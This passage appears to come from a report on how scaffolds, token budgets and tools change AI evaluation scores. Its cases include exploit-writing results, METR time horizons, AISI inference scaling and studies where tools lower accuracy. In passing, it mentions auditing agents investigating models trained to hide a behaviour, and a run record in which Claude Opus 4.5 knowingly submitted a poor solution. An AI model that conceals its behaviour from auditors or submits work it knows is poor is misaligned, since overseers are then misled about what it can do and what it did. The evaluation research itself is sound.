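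The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier tools had found most of what it could detect, although one heavily audited project is a small sample. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits probably helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Anthropic's crash counts are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. Mild crashes, which show that a flaw exists, roughly doubled, while cases of full control rose from none to ten.

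### Does the progress come from models or tools?

Comparisons in a fixed scaffold credit most of the 2026 jump in exploits to the model. They don't show that tools matter little, because a better model may also gain more from the same tools. Naptime's buffer-overflow results allow a rough test of this, with 20 attempts in every case:

| Model | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
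| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Switching to the better model without Naptime added 1 point, and giving the older model Naptime added 2. Making both changes added 81, so 78 of those points came from combining them. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have gained more, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did, if the prompt had mentioned a vulnerability. Still, Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models had trouble carrying out all the necessary steps with the tools, which would explain most of this pattern.

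All the published scores above for Mythos Preview belong in the right-hand column because the model could run code in every test, so its gain from tools is unknown. The gain is probably large for exploits, since on ExploitBench the model typically needed 110 to 200 turns to reach the top level, testing each part of the exploit before building the next. It may be smaller for finding flaws, because a model can sometimes recognise a mistake just by reading the code.

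## How much more do evaluators get from better scaffolds and larger budgets?

Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.02 would have reported almost no ability, and anyone with access to the model could have refuted the report by writing a better scaffold. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation before they publish a score. The usual gain from that effort indicates how much a quick test can underestimate a model's ability.

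### Improvements measured in training compute

Ten extra points in arithmetic and ten extra points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to raise the score by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

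1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the improvement.
2. Measure the same model's score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Toolformer outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer's underlying model and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so

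compute-equivalent gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 instead of just matching it. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. The gain was at least 7 on question answering, but there was no significant gain on translation, even though the model had a translation tool.

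This is weaker evidence than an on/off test, because Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different families of models. The definition also assumes efficient training, so the true gain would be below 20 if a better-trained text-only model could have matched Toolformer with less computation than GPT-3 used. Davidson and colleagues took all their figures from other people's papers and say they have more confidence in the overall pattern than in any single estimate.

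Most of the surveyed improvements, which also included prompting methods and ways of choosing among several answers, raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Epoch AI's summary of the survey gives the range as 5 to 20 times at the top of the page and 5 to 30 times further down. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of training, but some improvements also made every answer more expensive. For example, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on short programming problems when it worked inside an agent that explored many possible solutions, which took about 80 times as much computation per problem.

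The measure fails when a model can't do a task at all without the improvement, as with most of OSWorld, because there is no sensible way to estimate how much extra training would make up for not having a mouse. The numbers also describe models from 2023 and earlier. The difference in cost still matters, though. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. Few organisations could afford that, but many could afford to add a tool, so if an evaluator leaves out a cheap improvement, someone else may soon add it.

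### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reports results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths, for example

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

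where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR normally uses two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result, and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and have tuned them for their own models, so in February 2026 METR tested whether these would give longer time horizons.

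| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates both time horizons. For Opus 4.5, the commercial scaffold had the longer time horizon in about half of the samples. For GPT-5, METR's own scaffold had the longer one more often, but neither difference is statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models.

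These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction. METR checked one likely source of error, that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, by raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed. METR also thinks better prompts, such as ones that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve the commercial scaffolds' results.

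Run records show some ways an elaborate scaffold can hinder a model. Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited how many times it could query a function, and in several runs it used most of the queries in an automated script that never printed the results.

### What a test without a user leaves out

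METR's results surprised some critics, who believe that much of the progress programmers noticed in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from the models inside them. If they are right, tests in simple scaffolds underestimate what people can do with current systems.

METR replies that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the work, while its tests run without any human input. Many GPT-5 runs in Codex ended with an offer to do further work, though there was no user to respond. Real work may also involve a different mix of tasks.

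Both sides could be right, because they are considering different uses. Suppose a programmer at the bookshop asks Claude Code to change the discount rules. If the agent asks whether customers may combine two codes, a ten-second answer can prevent an hour of wasted work. In an autonomous test, the agent has to guess, so being good at involving the user doesn't raise a scaffold's score. METR's comparison is more relevant for judging what a model can do unattended, but it can't show how much a scaffold helps a person.

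It also leaves out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work better with Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller increase could matter.

Better scaffolds have made a large difference on at least one benchmark. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares the strongest models in a plain ReAct loop with the best agents that outside developers had built for SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The wording suggests a relative increase, such as from 40% to 56%, rather than 40 percentage points. The gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is becoming saturated, or scaffold developers need time to catch up with new models.

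### Ten to fifty times more tokens

A larger budget made little difference in METR's check, but it had a large effect on AISI's security tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt, and published the results in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models productively used 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations typically allow. Older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

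AISI's scaffold helped make these budgets useful by using compaction, which replaces older parts of a run's record with a summary so that the agent can keep working after the full record has become too long for the model's input. The number of tokens an agent can use well therefore depends partly on its scaffold.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, or

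success rate at budget B = s + k · log₂(B / B₀),

where s is the success rate at the starting budget B₀ and k is the gain per doubling. To illustrate why this matters, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k would be 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

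A low token cap reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One of its exercises, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Time horizons therefore depend on the budget too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's security tasks, this horizon rose from about 2 to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

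### Is the 25% gain relative or in points?

AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. These figures could be relative increases or percentage points, which would mean gains of very different sizes.

The 22% increase on Humanity's Last Exam must be relative, not a rise of 22 percentage points. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, reports that the average score rose by only 11.9 points when the budget increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The curves count all the questions solved so far and can never fall, so the increase over any part of that range can't exceed 11.9 points. Models averaged 41.7%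 at the highest budget, and 41.7 / 1.22 is about 34.2, so the increase was about 7.5 points.

The software figure appears in the same sentence, so it is very probably relative too. The two benchmarks are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. At the highest budgets, models averaged 65.7% on the first and 67.3% on the second. A relative increase of 25% would mean a rise from about 53% to 66%, or about 13 points.

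McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same ReAct scaffold and compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Tools | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Shell and Python | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Shell and Python | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
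| FrontierMath | Shell and Python | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | None | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the software benchmarks, the gain is measured from the top of the typical range of token limits. An evaluator who allows 7 or 16 million tokens gains almost nothing by allowing more, while one who stops at 1 million could miss about 13 points. Readers often can't tell which case applies. McFadyen and colleagues found no stated token limit in 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark scores.

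On Humanity's Last Exam, models without tools gained almost 12 points just from more reasoning tokens and more attempts. So if an evaluator gives an agent 5 million tokens and a text-only system 64,000, part of the difference between their scores comes from the budget rather than the tools.

Some of the gain also comes from a generous scoring rule. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the scaffold told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even without that feedback, a correct answer still counted if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have to choose among the submissions, so these scores resemble pass@k more than pass@1. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because the test used only 12 problems.

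*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found less benefit from extra computation. Across ten models, longer runs stopped helping after a point, and parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models often failed to choose the correct answer from among their attempts. The study did not use compaction, which may explain part of the difference from AISI's results.

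### Reports of large scaffold effects

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard scaffold from Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in Scale AI's scaffold.

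Zhang and colleagues took both scores from a website run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Morph gives the 45.9% score a margin of error of 3.6 points. Morph also notes that Scale AI's leaderboard mixes runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250, so a low score there can be due to the lower turn limit.

A test by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, makes Claude Code's advantage look smaller. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. This is close to the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported. Replacing Scale AI's scaffold with a plain command line thus removes more than half of the 9.5-point difference, and the remaining 4 points are close to the margin of error.

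OpenAI's models did depend on the scaffold in CAIS's tests. GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, its mini version 12 points higher and its nano version 15, while GPT-5 scored 25 points higher. METR found no advantage for GPT-5 in Codex, but it compared Codex with Triframe, which gives the model much more help than a bare command line. METR's preliminary results also suggested that GPT-5 did worse in ReAct than in Triframe. GPT-5 apparently needed more than the simplest loop, but not necessarily OpenAI's own scaffold.

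A poor match between scaffold and task can lower a score even more. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. A technical fault can do the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) mentions a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the low score is evidence of a bad connection rather than a bad design.

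### Swapping the scaffold or repeating the run

In October 2026, Liu and Han tested seven models in the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. Scores vary somewhat from run to run, so a difference between scaffolds means little unless it is larger than that variation.

The table shows the results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over repeated runs where there were any.

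| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| Average | 50% | 49% | 48% |

No scaffold was consistently the best. Even Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the others. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds turned success into failure or the reverse on 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run in the same scaffold. Switching models did so on 26%.

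With only 45 tasks, a difference of a few points could be chance, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on about 445 more tasks, nearly all of those remaining. Comparing three scaffolds in pairs for each of the four models gives 12 differences, and the 90% confidence interval for eight of them lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (−0.9 to 1.2).

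The remaining four differences all involve OpenCode and one of the two Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 tasks after such a cut-off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

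These results don't support the view that scaffolds generally matter more than models, at least for software repair. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, so the fairest test leaves out the weakest and strongest models in the table. Among the other five, the models' average scores span 13 points, while the scaffolds' span only 3. A particular combination of model and scaffold can still do much better or worse than these averages suggest.

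Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern when they ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, scores differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but token use differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% of the tasks using about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode solved 50% using about 1.1 million. Part of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens.

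In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took more steps and the scaffold never shortened the record of earlier steps.

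### What a plain loop already provides

Differences in what each comparison holds fixed help explain the conflicting results. METR, Liu and Han, and Vats and Golev compared scaffolds that all let the model act, see the result and try again. They found that refining this loop further adds little for most recent models. But the loop itself greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite, as did SWE-agent's special commands, which current models no longer seem to need.

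The loop may not need a shell for this kind of work. Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code in one test and the file-editing tools in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by at most one task. The two kinds of tool can apparently replace each other, which fits the small effect that Lin, Zhu and colleagues found when they banned code execution. That result is unlikely to carry over to writing exploits, where the agent has to test each step.

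Budgets account for much of what remains, and some differences that seem to come from scaffolds are probably due to budgets. If two scaffolds have the same cap of 1 million tokens, the one that resends a longer record at each step will run out sooner and score lower, even if it would do equally well with 10 million. A limit on turns or response length can also lower a scaffold's score, as it probably did for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B.

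For software tasks, a plain loop probably provides most of the gain, and a budget of several million tokens provides most of the rest. This conclusion draws on studies that used different models and tasks. To test it directly, an evaluator would have to run the same models as text-only systems, in a plain loop and in a refined scaffold, each at several budgets. The balance also differs by field. On AISI's security tasks, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, far beyond the point where extra tokens stopped helping with software repair.

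An evaluator with limited money would usually do better to run a plain loop with a large budget, and check that the score has stopped rising, than to spend weeks refining the scaffold. Trying a second scaffold is still worthwhile, because the exceptions are large and hard to predict. In CAIS's tests, Opus 4.5 needed only a bare command line to match the score Anthropic had reported, but the same setup would have understated GPT-5's score by 25 points.

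## When do tools fail to help or do harm?

Better scaffolds often added little to a plain loop, and sometimes a tool itself adds nothing or lowers the score. An average score doesn't show which answers changed. If the bookshop's model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both with and without an interpreter, the interpreter may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected ten wrong answers and made ten right ones wrong.

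### Problems the model could already solve

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that answer questions about images. Both write Python as they reason, for example to enlarge part of a photograph. In one run, an agent was asked what material a glove in a picture of street food was made of. It wrote a program that displayed the picture unchanged. A model without tools answered the same question correctly on its first try.

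The study compares each agent in its normal state with two settings that have no tools. In one, a prompt forbids the agent from using code. The other uses a separate text-only model, trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the worked examples rewritten to remove every tool call. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of these two settings. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

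Guo and colleagues describe this analysis as attribution rather than causal estimation. They checked whether the problems the agents solved could also be solved without tools. Neither comparison changes only the tools, so neither isolates their effect. The agent barred from writing code follows a prompt unlike those in its training, and the text-only model was trained differently. The percentages also leave out problems that an agent got wrong with tools but right without them. A problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two systems solves it, so each problem gets two chances to be solved without tools.

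A better estimate of the effect of tools comes from comparing each agent with its code-free version on the problems where the agent called a tool. In the table, "repaired" answers were wrong without tools and right with them, and "spoiled" answers were the reverse.

| Agent | Problems | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | All | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
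| DeepEyesV2 | Mathematics and logic | 39.8% | 37.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Thyme | All | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Thyme | Mathematics and logic | 31.7% | 43.1% | 22.0% | 3.3% |

DeepEyesV2's tools spoiled as many answers as they corrected. Thyme's results in mathematics and logic are an exception. It called a tool on only 123 of these problems, but the calls corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thyme may have done worse without code because the prompt was unfamiliar, but it may also have called tools mostly when it needed them.

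Even when the overlap is large, tools can help on particular tasks. DeepEyesV2 scored lower with tools on 9 of 15 benchmarks, but 8.4 points higher on TreeBench, a test of understanding real-world scenes. The researchers also ran a test in which they kept DeepEyesV2's programs in the record but blanked out the results. Its score changed by less than 2 points on 13 of the 15 benchmarks, so it was getting little information from most of its tool calls.

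### The cost of calling a tool

Giving models a calculator hurt their performance on school arithmetic much more. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models GSM8K problems, most of them altered with distractions such as irrelevant background. They then added the parts of tool use one at a time: the prompt format for calling functions, the calling procedure with a dummy tool that returns nothing useful, and a working calculator.

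| Model | No tools | Effect of format | Effect of calling a dummy tool | Effect of a working calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −4.0 | −37.9 | 27.8 | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | −12.8 | −27.6 | 24.8 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | −0.6 | −54.2 | 21.4 | 52.1% |

The calculator made up for only part of the loss caused by the calling procedure. The dummy tool probably exaggerates both that loss and the calculator's benefit, because useless output can mislead a model in ways that a correct result would not. But the net loss of 14 to 33 points does not depend on the dummy tool. It also does not depend on the distractions that the paper emphasises, since the loss on the original problems was 16 to 40 points.

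The models could also use plain reasoning to solve between 90% and 95% of the problems that they solved with the calculator but not with the dummy tool. In another condition, the tool returned the correct final answer, yet GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, below its score without tools. It must sometimes have received the right answer and reported something else.

Computation can help on GSM8K despite these results. Codex gained 6.4 points on the benchmark in 2022 by writing one program per problem, whereas a calculator requires the model to break the problem into separate requests. On HotpotQA, where the models had to combine facts from several passages, tools lowered their scores by at most 2.5 points.

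### Programs that imitate prose

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) found that telling a model to write code doesn't ensure that the code is useful. In Game 24, one of the paper's 14 tasks, the model has to combine given numbers, such as 1, 4, 6 and 12, to make 24. A useful program tries every order of the numbers with every operation. But the models often wrote a Python program that only evaluated a single guess, such as (6 × 4) × (12 − 1), so they still had to find the solution themselves.

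The researchers added "Use text" or "Use code" to each question and ran any code once to get the answer. GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Task | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% |
| Game 24 | 23% | 5% |
| Working out dates from a description | 88% | 64% |
| BoxLift, a planning task | 57% | 30% |

GPT-4o scored low on Game 24 because of the kind of program it wrote. With a longer prompt taken from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it still answered mostly in code but solved 88%. In the planning task, a correct program has to check constraints, optimise and simulate the result, and the models made mistakes in these steps. For the dates, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues suggest that code restricts how a model can express its reasoning, but they did not test this separately.

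A model that decides for itself when to run code can choose wrongly. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It often failed on numbers in between, which it still tried to multiply in text. The less capable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes in this test because they switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly difficult.

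Newer models may be better at choosing between text and code. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 69% of the Game 24 problems when told to use text and 82% when told to use code.

### Needless calls

GPT-4o used code too rarely for multiplication, but many models call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* split GSM8K for each model into easy problems, which the model solved at least half the time without tools, and hard problems, which it solved less often. When tools were available, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% on its easy problems and rose from 11.2% to 17.0% on its hard ones. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on its easy problems and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on its hard ones.

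Sorting problems by the score without tools exaggerates this contrast, because problems chosen for high scores tend to score lower on any repeat, and those chosen for low scores tend to score higher. This effect should be small for problems that a model solved 99.3% of the time over eight attempts each, so GPT-5.2's loss is probably real. The model called the tool only about once per ten easy problems. Unless more than 40% of those calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, part of the loss must come from merely offering the tool, as with Qwen3-30B on BeyondAIME.

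*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from web search. When it had to describe people, places and other things that users had asked about, it scored 0.85 out of 1 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each question would have raised the score to 0.94. Some of that increase is luck, because the better of two varying answers scores above the average even if search doesn't help.

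A small model may also be unable to use the tool. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 2% on GSM-Hard when it called a calculator on 97% of the problems, and 14% when Wu and colleagues allowed calls on only 20% of them.

### Training models to abstain

Training usually rewards a model only for a correct final answer, which encourages needless tool calls because they don't reduce the reward. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that calls increased during such training. Rewarding efficiency as well cut the number of calls by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

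A uniform penalty on calls could discourage them on difficult questions too. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore vary the penalty with difficulty. The model makes 16 attempts at each training question, at least two of them with tools disabled. An attempt that would normally earn the reward R earns

R · [d + (1 − d) · e^(−β(c − m))],

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that fail, c is the number of calls in this attempt, m is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and a correct attempt makes two calls more than necessary. It keeps 45% of its reward on a question that 14 attempts solve, but 92% on one that only two solve.

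Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method raised the average scores of three small models by 7% to 10% in relative terms and reduced their tool calls by 18% to 25%. It also gave extra weight to certain words during training, so the higher scores may not come from better decisions about tools.

All of the reduction in Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls came from questions that involve looking up facts. In mathematics, the model made 0.99 calls per problem after the new training, compared with 0.96 after ordinary training. It still made about one call per GSM8K problem, although the original model had solved 90.2% of them without any. Prompting the original model to use tools lowered its GSM8K score to 64.6%, and the new training raised it to 92.0%. The new training therefore made tool calls in mathematics less harmful, but did not reduce their number.

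### Code that runs and answers the wrong question

A program, like the agent that ran a fictional company, can do the wrong thing without raising an error. For example, if the bookshop's program counted refunded orders as sales, it would print a plausible but wrong total for March, and nothing would prompt the model to check it.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, examined 960 answers to AIME problems from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to use Python. All the code ran without errors in 36.0% of the 615 wrong answers, and some code failed in 39.4% of the 345 right ones. We can convert these percentages into approximate counts:

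| Code in the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| Some of it failed | 136 | 394 | 26% |

Code that runs is therefore a good sign, but more than half of the answers in which all the code ran were still wrong. Bai and colleagues blame 36.0% of the wrong answers on code that ran but misled the model. The counts can't establish that, because the model might have failed on many of these problems without code too. They also suggest that successful code may be more likely to mislead the model than failed code, but the model was right almost twice as often when all its code ran. This is probably partly because those problems were easier, since right answers contained fewer programs on average than wrong ones (1.47 against 2.11).

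Error messages sometimes helped. The last program ran without error in 65.5% of correct answers, and every program in the answer did in 60.6%, so the model recovered from an earlier failure in about 5% of correct answers.

Checking results could reduce false reassurance. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models check intermediate results and revise failed attempts more often. Stronger models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained three models on examples of this behaviour, and two improved. But a check helps only if it can expose the mistake. The software agents described earlier often ran tests that their faulty patches passed, which is one reason running project code added so little.

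### Tools that distract

A tool can also take time away from more useful work. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, studied a scaffold that rewrites itself. Over three rounds, a model reads the records of failed software repairs and edits the agent's prompt, stored lessons, tools and automatic reminders. The model almost never wrote new tools, so the researchers supplied one called `find_duplicates`, which finds repeated sections of code. They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on C++ repairs where they thought it could help.

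Without the tool, rewriting the scaffold raised the success rate from 11.1% to 22.2%. With the tool installed from the start, the rate fell from 11.1% to 9.3%, ending 12.9 points below the result without the tool. The researchers concluded from the run records that the tool took up some of the agent's steps and attention, and that the model spent its rounds fitting the tool in instead of writing rules. In the main experiment on C++ repairs, rules such as never editing test files and compiling the code before submitting had helped raise the same model's score from about 13% to 87%.

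The size of the harm is very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 54 attempts, three at each of 18 tasks. If so, the difference is 12 successes against 5, which could be due to chance. The researchers also appear to have run the rewriting process only once in each condition, with one model and one language.

In *AuditBench* (2026), a tool also distracted agents that were investigating models trained to hide a particular behaviour. The tool alters the model under investigation to make it more honest, but the altered model often reports faults it doesn't have, and the agent then follows false leads. On one group of models, agents with this tool scored 11 points below the default agent.

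### When to expect no gain

Let s be the share of tasks that a model solves without a tool, r the share of its failures that the tool repairs, and h the share of its successes that the tool spoils. Then

tool gain = (1 − s) · r − s · h.

Here r is the share of tasks the model would fail without the tool that the tool fixes, and h is the share it would solve without the tool that the tool breaks. For a model that solves half the tasks on its own, the tool leaves the score unchanged when r equals h. For a model that solves 90%, r has to be nine times as large as h just to keep the score the same, so even rare damage can outweigh the repairs, which is why tools so often lower scores on easy problems.

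The formula suggests three conditions under which a tool should add nothing:

- The model already solves nearly all the tasks.
- Its failures come from something the tool doesn't supply.
- It doesn't call the tool, or can't use it properly.

GSM8K meets the first condition for strong models. *The Tool Illusion*, a 2026 study of web agents, provides another example. It found that tools written by GPT-5-mini consistently helped weaker models but generally lowered GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 could presumably already do what the tools offered.

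Geometry is an example of the second condition. Bai and colleagues found that Python helped much less there than in algebra or number theory, because success depended more on setting up the problem correctly than on calculating. The self-rewriting scaffold followed the same pattern. Across 24 combinations of programming language and model, Yang, Yang and colleagues found larger gains where the original agent made more mistakes that a rule could prevent (correlation 0.81). Python projects had the fewest such mistakes, and the gain there was about zero.

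Llama 3.2 with its calculator meets the third condition, as does Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis. Adding a tool that ranks likely causes helped the three models that called it but made Qwen3-8B, which rarely called it, less accurate.

The image agents fit this pattern less well. DeepEyesV2's code-free version failed 38% of the problems on which the agent called a tool, so the tools had room to help, even though the overlap of 93.2% suggests that the agent didn't need them. The tools fixed only 24% of these failures and led the agent to fail 15% of the problems that the code-free version had solved, so the two effects cancelled out. The overlap explains why most of the agent's successes didn't depend on tools, but not why the tools fixed so few failures.

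The conditions are also better at predicting that a tool won't help than how much harm it will do. They imply that a calculator should add little on GSM8K, but not that it should lower scores by 14 to 33 points. Because the conditions were drawn from these cases, the fit between them is only a weak test.

The third condition is the hardest to judge in advance because it can depend on a few words in the prompt. An evaluator who tried only the prompt "Use code" would have concluded that code made GPT-4o worse at Game 24, but the AutoGen prompt raised its score to 88%.

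## What else changes when tools are switched on?

When an evaluator switches on a tool, other things can change besides the wording of the prompt, including the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the way the scaffold collects the answer. Each of these is a confound, a second difference between the two conditions that can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Some confounds inflate the tool gain and others hide part of it.

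### Tokens and attempts

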